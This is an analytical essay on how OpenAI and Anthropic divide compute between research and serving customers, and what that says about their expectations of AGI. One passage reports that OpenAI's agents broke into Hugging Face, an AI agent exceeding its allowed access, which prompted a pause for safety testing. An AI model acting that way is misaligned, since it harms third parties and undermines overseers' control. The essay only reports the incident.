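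Dean called this part of his forecast a best guess, and its starting point is doubtful. He assumed that training runs used ten times as much compute as experiments in 2024, but Denain and Wu estimated that final training runs took less than 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute that year. Dean may have counted large runs that never led to a released model, but that would probably not explain the whole difference. If OpenAI was already using much of its R&D compute for experiments, then doing so in 2027 would not show that it was about to automate research.

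Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised the figure to about 75%. After METR published its findings about Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) calculated that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which put reality five months ahead of the scenario.

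They now think a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

Being five months ahead of the scenario would make November 2026 equivalent to the scenario's April 2027, when Dean's imaginary company gives customers 19% of its compute. A real company with the same speed-up might well give them much more. Dean guessed the division before anyone had measured such a speed-up, and METR's evidence suggests that a company can get one without dividing its compute the way he guessed.

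### Whether research needs more chips or more researchers

Premise 2 of the argument about beliefs is that more R&D compute would bring AGI sooner. Whether this is true, and which use of R&D compute matters most, depends on how well researchers can make up for a lack of chips. A good researcher might avoid a large experiment by designing a clever smaller one. But if some ideas can only be tested at large scale, a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips to run their experiments.

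Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this using data on OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, between research compute and researchers. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs raises its compute per researcher by σ%:

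ln(research compute ÷ researchers) = σ × ln(wage ÷ price of compute) + constant

If σ is above 1, compute and researchers are substitutes, so a company can make up for a shortage of one with more of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and at zero the company needs them in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels.

Whitfill and Wu got σ = 2.58 from this equation, which implies that compute and labor are strong substitutes. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the companies responded by using far more of it per employee.

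Whitfill and Wu then replaced research compute with the number of experiments it could support at close to the size of the company's largest models, because researchers need larger experiments to learn about larger models. This gave a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Chips had become cheaper, but models had grown so fast that the price of one such experiment had risen faster than salaries. The companies had not replaced experiments with people, so the two seemed to be complements.

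The data can't settle which version is right. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimate implies a very different ratio. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't affect either result if the true ratio was constant, but it could distort both if the true ratio changed over the years.

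The assumption causes a further problem for the version based on large experiments. That version controls for training compute, but the research compute it tries to explain is just training compute divided by three, so it can detect substitution only through changes in the number of employees. This helps to explain why the equation fits the data almost perfectly, and it makes the estimate of zero less convincing. The 2.58 estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. It fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated them differently, which would make compute and researchers weak complements.

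Their formula can also show how a company should divide R&D compute between experiments and AI researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and the best division is 90% for experiments and 10% for AI researchers. If the models then become efficient enough for each chip running them to do ten times as much research work, the best ratio of experiment compute to AI researcher compute changes by a factor of 10^(1−σ).

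| σ | AI researchers' share before | AI researchers' share after |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 10% | 81% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0 | 10% | 1% |

If σ is 2.58, the company should use most of its research chips to run AI researchers, which would greatly increase its inference. If σ is zero, it needs only a tenth as many chips to run the same number of researchers, and should use almost all the rest for experiments. Dean's 6% is much closer to the second result because he also expected a shortage of chips for experiments.

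The value of σ also affects how much compute a company should take from customers. If compute and researchers are substitutes, Whitfill and Wu think a "software-only intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without more chips, is at least possible. A company that expected one would have reason to move chips from customers to AI researchers, since a small lead could become very large. If compute and researchers are complements, Whitfill and Wu find such an explosion implausible. More chips would still speed up research, so premise 2 would hold. But a leader could not pull away just by running more agents, so it would do better to keep earning money for chips.

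Companies have little published theory to help them divide compute among experiments, inference and training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, treats the three as separate constraints that could each hold up progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the division to future research.

### Saving experiments by thinking longer

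*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models use a fixed amount of compute for experiments. It has eight AI research tasks, such as choosing which text to train a small model on. The model being tested plans experiments and interprets the results, but a second model writes and runs all the code, so programming skill doesn't affect the outcome. Each attempt has up to 40 hours on one H100. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, to work under the same limits, and compared each model with the best human attempt.

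The main measure is the compute multiplier. A model that needs 20 chip-hours to reach a score that took the best expert 40 has a multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest, 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the models' final results, ignoring compute, was doubling about every 15 months.

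Doubling every three months is a 16-fold rise in a year. If real research followed the same trend, better models would add more to a company's effective compute for experiments than any plausible transfer of chips from customers. Premise 2 would still be true, but moving chips to research would matter much less than having the best model to plan the experiments.

Jaffe and Sherburn also tested whether more inference could replace experiments. They had Claude Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments instead of waiting. It predicted results, searched the literature more widely and set rules for when to stop a failing run. Its multiplier rose by 38%, but the interval ran from −14% to +118%, so there may have been no gain. The total cost rose by 53%.

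On a single chip, the extra thinking would not be worth the money. It cost roughly $140 per attempt, while 40 hours on an H100 cost about $100, so a 38% gain was worth only about $38 of chip time. But an AI company might run an experiment on 100 chips, where the same gain would be worth $3,800 and the thinking might cost little more. If the result holds at that scale, companies that run large experiments have a strong reason to use more inference internally, and someone who saw only the total for inference could mistake that internal use for customer demand.

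The tasks are easier than real AI research, partly because each has a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, the multipliers of the two models they tested fell by about half. They also labelled 540 submissions from the models and found only tuning, combinations and modifications of known methods, with no truly new ideas. The test doesn't cover choosing which problems are worth working on. However, an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost about $282, compared with about $9,100 for one by a human expert, so the model would probably do better with an equal budget.

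Jaffe and Sherburn then put their trend into Cunningham and colleagues' model to see when AI could keep speeding up its own improvement. If AI did all the research, it could do this under most of the assumptions that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible, for almost any split of spending between experiments and AI researchers. If a third of research spending still went to human researchers, AI could do this only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending. So even a company that expects a rapid chain of improvements may see little reason to take chips from customers until AI has replaced nearly all of its researchers.

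### Whether AGI pays off through research or through customers

In 2025 Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary work across the economy rather than research. Erdil has also made the case for an even split between training and inference.

Erdil and Barnett first argue that little of past growth came from research. American output per hour of work grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022. They attribute about 0.2 percentage points of that to private R&D, and about 0.4 points, roughly a fifth of the growth, to private and public R&D together. American employers also spend about 20 times as much on other labour as on R&D labour, so an AI able to do any job could earn far more outside research. And a company that makes a discovery usually captures only part of its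 value, because others copy it.

They also doubted that automating AI research would greatly speed up AI, because they expected experiments to hold it back. They pointed out that compute for experiments had been growing three- to fourfold a year, and that AI software had been improving at a similar rate. They cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery in American manufacturing. They calculated that if AI research had the same elasticity, a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold.

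Their last argument was that research jobs need many kinds of skill. They judged that only six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job needed abstract reasoning alone. Others required, for example, laboratory work or managing long projects with other people. They concluded that by the time AI could do all of a researcher's job, it would already be able to do most other jobs.

If Erdil and Barnett are right, premise 3 looks much weaker. A company that expected AGI in two years would get most of the benefit by running it for customers, which strengthens the case for preparing to serve them now. They also expect progress to come mainly from more computing infrastructure, which revenue helps pay for. If a company gives customers a large share of its compute, that could then be a sign that it expects AGI soon.

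The best reply is again that revenue will go to whichever companies have good enough models, so companies should put research first and serve customers later. Erdil and Barnett would answer that AI will take over work gradually, so there will be valuable customers all along and no clear moment to switch. Putting research first makes more sense if the change is sudden.

Erdil and Barnett's doubts about automating research are weaker for AI than for medicine. AI researchers work almost entirely on computers, and agents can already write the code, start the experiments and read the results. The historical growth figures also reflect what a small number of expensive human researchers achieved, so they can't show what would happen if research labour became very cheap. METR's findings at Anthropic are the strongest evidence against Erdil and Barnett here, since AI seems to have sped up AI research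 considerably while people still do much of it. But METR measured progress mostly on well-defined tasks, and a doubling of pace doesn't rule out experiments limiting progress later.

The companies' leaders don't seem to share Erdil and Barnett's view. Erdil and Barnett cite Altman, who expected AI's effect on scientific progress to "surpass everything else", and Amodei and Hassabis, who also emphasise research. But much of the research these leaders describe would be for customers. If a drug company pays Anthropic to run models that look for new medicines, that counts as serving compute. So a company could need a great many chips for customers even if its leaders expect AGI to arrive soon and be used mainly for research.

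## OpenAI's division of compute

OpenAI's leaders have said publicly when they expect AI to do their research, and outsiders know more about how the company divides its compute than about how most of its rivals do. Journalists have seen investor documents, internal forecasts and two years of audited accounts. These sources cover different costs, so they can give different R&D shares for the same year.

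### 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, about $5 billion of it on R&D and a little under $2 billion on inference for its own customers. Both figures come from September 2024 investor documents that The Information and The New York Times reported on. The documents put inference at $1.8 billion.

The R&D share is 74% on those figures if OpenAI booked its research compute in two yearly instalments, as Epoch AI assumed. It would be 69% if the booked amount was the whole cost and 77% if there were three instalments. The Information later reported that OpenAI spent $2.4 billion on inference and hosting in 2024, which would lower the share to 68%. With inference rounded to $2 billion, the share is 71%, near the middle of the 68% to 77% range.

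The documents relied on forecasts for the last quarter of the year, so Epoch AI checked them against OpenAI's revenue of about $3.7 billion. Total compute spending of around $6 billion was plausible because the company was making large losses. The estimate leaves out Microsoft's use of OpenAI's models, which Epoch AI thinks may have taken less compute than OpenAI's own inference. Even if the two were equal, R&D's share would still have been about 56%.

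### 2025

Epoch AI reports that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference. It also estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity grew during the year from 386,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million for the later figure, as its power capacity rose from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts.

According to Sevilla and colleagues, OpenAI spent $8.3 billion on R&D compute, plus about $600 million on related costs such as networking. They calculate that inference cost $8.8 billion, because OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and reportedly kept 33% of it after paying for inference. The R&D share was therefore about 49%. Free users accounted for 40% to 50% of the inference spending.

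OpenAI spent more on customers in 2025 than it had planned. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, which summarises reporting by The Information, inference costs quadrupled that year, and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice because demand exceeded its expectations. These high prices make R&D's share of compute slightly lower when measured in dollars than in chips. If a third of the inference spending went on chips that cost 50% more than usual, R&D's share of the chips would be about 51%.

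### The audited accounts

In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had spent $34 billion in 2025, including about $19 billion on research and development, and had earned $13 billion in revenue. The independent journalist Ed Zitron had shared the audited figures with the newspaper. Zitron's own account, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, also lists how much of each cost OpenAI paid to Microsoft, its main cloud provider.

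| Line in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 | Paid to Microsoft in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and development | $7.8 billion | $19.2 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Cost of revenue | $2.7 billion | $7.5 billion | $6.0 billion |
| Sales and marketing | $1.1 billion | $5.7 billion | $0.5 billion |
| General and administrative | $0.9 billion | $1.6 billion | less than $0.1 billion |
| Total | $12.5 billion | $34.0 billion | $17.2 billion |

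The total covers the cost of running the company. It excludes a large one-off accounting loss from OpenAI's former corporate structure, which brought the reported net loss to about $39 billion.

Research and development made up 75% of OpenAI's combined spending on research and development and cost of revenue in 2024, and 72% in 2025. By this measure, OpenAI's priorities hardly changed. But research and development spending covers more than compute, and cost of revenue may leave out much of the compute for free users. Sevilla and colleagues suspect that OpenAI counts that compute as sales and marketing, because free access is its main form of advertising.

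The accounts still suggest that R&D got somewhat more than half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. Zitron thinks the $10.6 billion research payment to Microsoft was most likely for training models. If all of it went to R&D compute, and inference cost $8.8 billion, the R&D share was 55%. Subtracting Sevilla and colleagues' estimates for staff, data and offices, about $6 billion in all, from the full research line instead leaves $13.2 billion and an R&D share of 60%, though some of the remainder may be staff costs they underestimated.

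The figures for inference are less consistent. OpenAI paid Microsoft only $0.5 billion under sales and marketing, far less than the roughly $4 billion that free users cost. It may have served many of them on other companies' chips or booked the cost elsewhere. An earlier article in Zitron's newsletter, *Here's How Much OpenAI Spends On Inference*, cited documents showing $5 billion of inference on Microsoft's cloud in the first half of 2025. That is hard to reconcile with $6 billion of payments for cost of revenue over the whole year, unless OpenAI booked some of the inference, such as generating synthetic data, as research. If all of that inference was for customers and the second half cost at least as much, the R&D share was at most 45%. "Roughly even" is therefore a fair description of 2025, but estimates of the R&D share range from 45% to 60%.

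### Plans for 2026

On 5 May 2026 Brockman testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the company expected to spend $50 billion on computing power that year, up from about $30 million in 2017. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that costs rose as OpenAI developed more advanced models and served more people. Brockman did not say how the $50 billion would be divided between research and customers.

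In early 2026, OpenAI forecast that it would spend $32 billion on training in 2026 and about $65 billion in 2027, according to The Decoder. It expected to spend $665 billion on training and running models through 2030, with nearly $440 billion of that going to training. If "training" in these forecasts covers all R&D compute and the rest of the $50 billion for 2026 is for customers, the R&D share that year would be 64%.

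| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $8.3 billion | $32 billion |
| Serving compute | $2 billion | $8.8 billion | $18 billion |
| R&D share | 71% | 49% | 64% |

In 2025, about two thirds of the increase in OpenAI's compute spending went to serving customers. This fits Altman's remark to reporters that August that "most of what we're building out at this point is the inference" (quoted in Willison 2025). Under the 2026 plan, more than 70% of the increase would go to training.

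Customers may again have taken more compute than OpenAI planned. The forecasts assumed revenue of $30 billion in 2026. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports $10 billion for the third quarter, which implies a little under $7 billion for the second. If first-quarter revenue was $6 billion, in line with monthly revenue at the end of 2025, and the fourth quarter matches the third, the year's total will be about $33 billion. OpenAI also cut its prices, so it had to serve more tokens for each dollar of revenue. In *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), Friar announced an 80% price cut for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and said that engineering improvements had lowered serving costs by 20%.

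OpenAI's losses don't show how much compute it bought for research. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports an operating loss of $10.9 billion for the third quarter, which means total costs of about $21 billion. Those costs include salaries and marketing as well as compute for both research and customers. A stock-market prospectus might separate them, but OpenAI has put off any listing until 2027.

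### Why the R&D share fell while research grew

R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell from about 71% to about 49% in 2025, but spending on R&D compute rose by two thirds. R&D capacity grew faster than R&D spending, because a year's spending includes months before the newest chips arrived. If each year's average share held at year-end, R&D had about 270,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 850,000 a year later.

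Research's falling share of compute suggests that OpenAI's leaders had become less focused on AGI. By the formula, they put about 2.4 times as much weight on research as on customers in 2024, and about equal weight on each in 2025. But the growing research budget suggests that they had become more focused on AGI. In 2025, OpenAI had about $4.3 billion left from customer revenue after the cost of serving customers. It spent nearly twice that on R&D compute, so investors paid for about half of that compute.

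These signals conflict because demand from customers grew much faster than anything else. Revenue rose 3.5-fold, and people also began to use reasoning models, which need more compute for each answer because they work through a problem at length first and so use many more tokens. After GPT-5's release in August 2025, Altman said that the share of Plus subscribers who used reasoning models each day had risen from 7% to 24%, and the share of free users from under 1% to 7% (Dataconomy, 2025).

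A defender of the argument about beliefs can reply that OpenAI could have turned some of these people away. To keep its R&D share at 71% in 2025, the company would have had to move about $3.8 billion of compute from customers to research. That would have left $5 billion for customers, slightly more than the $4.5 billion that paying users cost, so OpenAI could have kept the old split by dropping nearly all its free users.

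Its leaders chose not to, and I think this is the best evidence in OpenAI's figures for long timelines, because free users bring in little money directly. But OpenAI has other reasons to serve them, because some later subscribe and others see ads, which it introduced in February 2026. By August, ads were bringing in about $1 billion a year, well short of the roughly $4 billion that free users cost in 2025. Friar argued in January, in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), that wide adoption leads to revenue, which pays for the next round of compute and research. If she is right, leaders with short timelines could also want a large free service, provided the money arrives in time to be useful.

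### Altman's order of priority

OpenAI ran short of compute after it released GPT-5, so its leaders had to choose whom to turn away. On 10 August 2025 Altman promised to explain how the company would make trade-offs, and gave "research vs product" as an example. Two days later he published an order of priority, which The Stack reproduced:

1. Paying ChatGPT users would get more total usage than before GPT-5.
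2. Developers who pay for API access would get the capacity already allocated to them, which left room for about 30% growth.
3. The free version of ChatGPT would improve.
4. New API demand would come last.

Altman added that OpenAI would roughly double its compute over the next five months.

The list does not mention research. OpenAI may have already set aside chips for its researchers and been dividing only what was left, or the researchers may have been giving up chips and Altman saw no reason to tell customers. Outsiders can't tell which, so the list is weak evidence about when OpenAI expects AGI.

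OpenAI's order of priority is more informative about free users. OpenAI put them ahead of new developers who were ready to pay for every token, so it was willing to give up some immediate revenue to improve the free service. This fits Friar's emphasis on wide adoption better than it fits an attempt to earn as much as possible that year.

OpenAI's other public statements about its compute are less useful. In November 2025 a spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that every dollar the company invested in AI infrastructure went to serving its users, according to Fortune (2025). Taken literally, this was false, since R&D was using about half of OpenAI's compute. Fortune also reported that the company was spending almost $100 billion on backup capacity for unforeseen demand from products and research.

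### The closure of Sora

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would close Sora, its video app. The closure also ended an agreement for Disney to invest $1 billion.

Estimates of how much compute closing Sora freed vary widely. Sevilla and colleagues put the cost of Sora's videos at roughly $250 million by the end of 2025, less than 3% of that year's inference spending. Their assumptions imply about $6 million a day at the November peak. Forbes had estimated $15 million a day, according to Semafor's *OpenAI shuts down Sora gaming app* (2026). Over a full year, these daily rates would come to between 4% and 11% of the $50 billion OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026. The true saving was probably near or below the low end, because downloads had peaked in November.

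Reports also differ about where the compute went. OpenAI told Engadget that it was closing the app "as we focus and compute demand grows" and that Sora's researchers would work on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI wanted to move resources to more profitable investments. Semafor identified OpenAI's coding business as one of these. *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Video App After Six Months* (2026), an AI-written article in The Machine Herald, cites a report by The Decoder that the compute would go to a new language model codenamed Spud.

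Even if the report about Spud is right, it doesn't show whether researchers or customers gained compute. Altman had said that Spud had already finished pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. OpenAI could have used Sora's chips for the rest of Spud's training, which is R&D, or to run the finished model for customers. If the chips went to coding customers, the R&D share did not change. Sora's closure shows that OpenAI's leaders preferred coding to video when chips were short, but a company that gave no thought to AGI might have made the same choice.

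### The 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI promised its Superalignment team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team never received it. Half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after its two leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

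According to Quartz, one person said OpenAI had not specified whether the team would get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. The difference matters less than the promise being tied to the compute OpenAI had "secured" by mid-2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. A fifth of that would have been about 5% of its capacity at the end of 2024 and just over 1% at the end of 2025. These figures would be higher if "secured" included contracts for chips that had not yet arrived.

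OpenAI would therefore have given up little by keeping its promise after the first year or so. Leaders who expected superintelligence within a few years might have given the team its compute because they wanted the safety research, or refused its requests because they wanted to get there first. The team's work was part of R&D, so moving its chips to other researchers would not have changed the R&D share. The broken pledge is better evidence of how seriously OpenAI takes its public promises on compute than of when it expects superintelligence, and it is a reason to treat the 64% planned for 2026 with caution.

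### The automated research intern

In an October 2025 livestream, Altman said it was plausible that OpenAI would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028 (Chen 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). These dates are the nearest thing to a public AGI timeline that compute figures can be compared with, though a system could do AI research well and still be poor at other intellectual work.

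OpenAI announced on 6 September 2026 that it had met the first goal. It defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI measured this itself, and it had an interest in finding success because it had publicly promised the intern. Details in the announcement suggest that the word "intern" is about right. Agents succeeded more often in July than in January, but a person had to step in at least once in over half of their successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. High-level planning made up very little of their work.

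OpenAI kept its March 2028 goal and says it is making strong progress towards it. Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August 2026, partly because the company had more compute. This suggests that research compute kept growing in 2026, as OpenAI had planned, but it doesn't show whether R&D's share of total compute rose.

Safety problems also affected how much compute researchers could use. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for about two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Between 20 July and 6 August, it used most of its Astra models' reinforcement learning compute to test safety and security improvements. An outsider who saw training fall during those weeks could easily have thought that OpenAI's priorities had changed, when it was responding to an accident.

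When Altman announced the two goals, OpenAI was using about half its compute for customers and had been buying expensive capacity to keep up with demand. Anyone applying the argument about beliefs then would have doubted that he meant what he said. Eleven months later, OpenAI had met the first goal by its own measure. The intern didn't depend on a high R&D share, because researchers' agents probably use only a few per cent of the company's compute. The March 2028 goal is a harder test, because if that system can design its own experiments, it could use far more chips than the intern does, and OpenAI's leaders would have to decide whether to take them from customers.

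## Anthropic's division of compute

Anthropic's leaders expect powerful AI sooner than most. Amodei's hunch is that a "country of geniuses" will arrive between early 2027 and early 2029. If companies that expect AGI sooner give research a larger share of their compute, Anthropic should give it a larger share than its rivals do.

Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. If "training" covers all R&D compute, about 60% of its compute spending went to R&D, compared with roughly 49% at OpenAI.

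Anthropic's own accounts became public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which includes the prospectus an American company has to file before it sells shares to the public. An amendment a week later added third-quarter results.

The accounts support the press total of $6.8 billion. They show about $4.4 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure in the first nine months of 2025, according to *Anthropic*, a profile of the company by the research firm Sacra. The press total would mean that Anthropic spent about $2.4 billion in the fourth quarter, a plausible increase from $2.1 billion in the third. The split between training and inference is harder to check.

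### Revenue for each dollar of compute

The table shows Anthropic's revenue and its compute and infrastructure expense, in billions of dollars. Some quarterly expenses come from subtracting one published total from another, and the figure for the last quarter of 2025 relies on the total reported in the press.

| Quarter | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
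| Q1 2025 | 0.4 | 0.9 | $0.40 |
| Q2 2025 | 0.8 | 1.4 | $0.57 |
| Q3 2025 | 1.4 | 2.1 | $0.67 |
| Q4 2025 | 2.0 | about 2.4 | about $0.84 |
| Q1 2026 | 4.7 | 3.4 | $1.40 |
| Q2 2026 | 11.6 | 5.6 | $2.08 |
| Q3 2026 | 17.0 | 9.9 | $1.72 |

Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the 2026 figures are unaudited.

Lorica (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO*, was most impressed by the rise from 40 cents to $2.08, and notes that the expense includes training new models as well as serving customers. That makes the rise ambiguous. If *r* is the R&D share and *m* is the revenue that each dollar of serving compute brings in, then

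revenue per dollar of compute = (1 − r) × m

The ratio rises if customers become more profitable to serve or if the company gives less of its compute to research. If Anthropic had kept its R&D share at 60% throughout, each dollar of serving compute would have brought in $1.00 in early 2025 and $5.20 in the second quarter of 2026. A falling R&D share probably explains part of the ratio's rise, although a fivefold improvement in five quarters is possible because models became cheaper to run and businesses paid a lot for coding agents.

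According to Forlini (2026), *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Anthropic tells investors that it is focused on improving this ratio. That is a slightly odd goal for a company whose leaders expect AGI soon, since every dollar it moves from serving customers to research immediately lowers the ratio. But it can also raise the ratio by making its models cheaper to run, which takes nothing from research.

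The ratio fell in the third quarter. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and attributed the loss mainly to two costs. One was $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, which are unrelated to compute. The other was the $5 billion of expensive short-term compute, just over half of the quarter's compute bill.

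Each extra dollar of compute spending also came with less extra revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Between the first and second quarters, compute spending rose by $2.2 billion and revenue by $6.8 billion, or about $3.15 of revenue for each extra dollar spent on compute. Between the second and third, compute spending rose by $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or about $1.25. Higher chip prices explain some of the drop, and *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million. Anthropic may also have given more of the new compute to its researchers, but its accounts don't report that share separately.

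### One line for research and customers

Anthropic's accounts list expenses by kind. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, gives the main ones for the first half of 2026:

- $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure
- $3.15 billion for personnel
- $3.17 billion for sales, marketing and partnerships

Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense includes both the chips that train new Claude models and the chips that serve customers. Sacra warns that the ratio of revenue to this expense is therefore not a gross margin.

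One press report, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026), gives Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026 as $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers and $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research. That would be an R&D share of 80%, but the two amounts add up to $12.1 billion, well above the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in total.

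They match the sum of compute and personnel, which was also $12.1 billion, so the research figure may include salaries. If it includes all of them, R&D compute was $6.55 billion and the R&D share was 73%. This is a guess from the arithmetic, and nobody seems to have confirmed it.

Kahn's figure of $2.4 billion is also surprisingly low. It implies that Anthropic spent 15 cents on compute for every dollar its customers paid, compared with about 59 cents based on press figures for 2025. Costs can fall quickly when a company moves to newer chips and more efficient models, but a fall of three quarters within months would be remarkable.

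Strauss and O'Reilly report that more than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and that Anthropic doesn't disclose how much it earns through each or pays to each. If any of those companies served Claude on chips that Anthropic didn't pay for, Anthropic's accounts leave out some serving compute, and estimates based on them overstate R&D's share of compute.

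### Estimating the R&D share in the third quarter

Without a published split, an outsider can assume a cost of serving customers and see what is left for research. Let *c* be serving compute as a share of revenue. Then

R&D share = 1 − c × revenue ÷ compute expense

In the third quarter of 2026, revenue was $16.96 billion and compute expense was $9.86 billion, so

R&D share = 1 − 1.72c

| Serving compute as a share of revenue | Serving compute | R&D compute | R&D share |
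|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $8.5 billion | $1.4 billion | 14% |
| 40% | $6.8 billion | $3.1 billion | 31% |
| 30% | $5.1 billion | $4.8 billion | 48% |
| 15% | $2.5 billion | $7.3 billion | 74% |

The calculation assumes that the expense covers only R&D and serving compute. Some of it probably goes to other uses, such as running Claude for the company's own sales staff or storing files. The calculation also assumes that *c* includes the cost of free users, who use compute without adding to revenue.

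Anthropic's whole compute budget was 58% of its revenue, so serving customers can't have cost more than that. OpenAI spent 67% of its revenue on inference in 2025, so Anthropic must have been serving its customers more profitably than OpenAI did that year. Amodei's toy model assumes $3 of revenue per dollar of serving compute, which would make *c* 33% and the R&D share in the third quarter 43%.

The 14% estimate is hard to believe. It would mean Anthropic spent $1.4 billion on R&D compute in the quarter, not much more than its 2025 average of about $1 billion a quarter, even though its total compute spending had risen nearly fivefold in a year. A company that released several new models in 2026 and was competing closely with OpenAI is unlikely to have kept research spending almost flat. The R&D share could have been as high as in 2025, but only if serving customers cost about 23% of revenue.

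The R&D share therefore probably fell in 2026, though by an unknown amount. But even at an R&D share of 31%, Anthropic spent about three times as much on R&D compute per quarter as it did on average in 2025.

### The effect of expensive short-term compute

Comparing the second and third quarters is risky because a rise in chip prices can look like a sharp turn towards research. If serving customers had cost 40% of revenue in both quarters, the R&D share would have risen from 17% to 31%. But if Anthropic had paid 21% more for all its compute and used it exactly as before, serving costs would have risen from 40% to 48% of revenue, and the R&D share would have stayed at 17%.

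Anthropic hasn't disclosed the premium it paid for short-term compute. If the premium was 50%, the same $5 billion of chips would have cost $3.3 billion under long contracts. Anthropic would then have earned $2.07 for each dollar of compute, almost exactly what it earned in the second quarter. So a premium of that size could explain the whole fall in the ratio, provided Anthropic bought little short-term compute in the second quarter.

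The premium also makes the split in dollars differ from the split in chips. In the case where the R&D share was 31% in dollars, and again assuming that short-term compute cost 50% more, research had about 38% of the compute, measured at long-contract prices, if customers used all of the expensive chips. If research ran entirely on expensive chips, it had about 25%. Customers are more likely to have used them, because Anthropic had to meet demand at short notice, but its published figures don't show who did.

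Anthropic's spending may eventually follow its use of chips more closely, because it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity in data centres that its partners build and run for it.

### Choices Anthropic made when compute was short

Anthropic told investors that it had sometimes wanted more compute than cloud companies would supply, according to Franzen. How it divided its compute at those times might reveal more about its priorities than a yearly average.

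The clearest example is Anthropic's 2026 limits on customers' use of Claude. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* says the new limits frustrated many customers. Someone who thinks Anthropic puts AGI first could argue that it set them to keep compute for research.

How to interpret the limits depends on how Anthropic divided its compute, which outsiders can't see. If customers were using only a quarter of it, the company could have lifted many of the limits by taking a small part of its researchers' chips, and choosing not to would be good evidence that its leaders put research first. If customers were using 80%, there was little left to take from research, and the limits may only mean that Anthropic had run out of chips.

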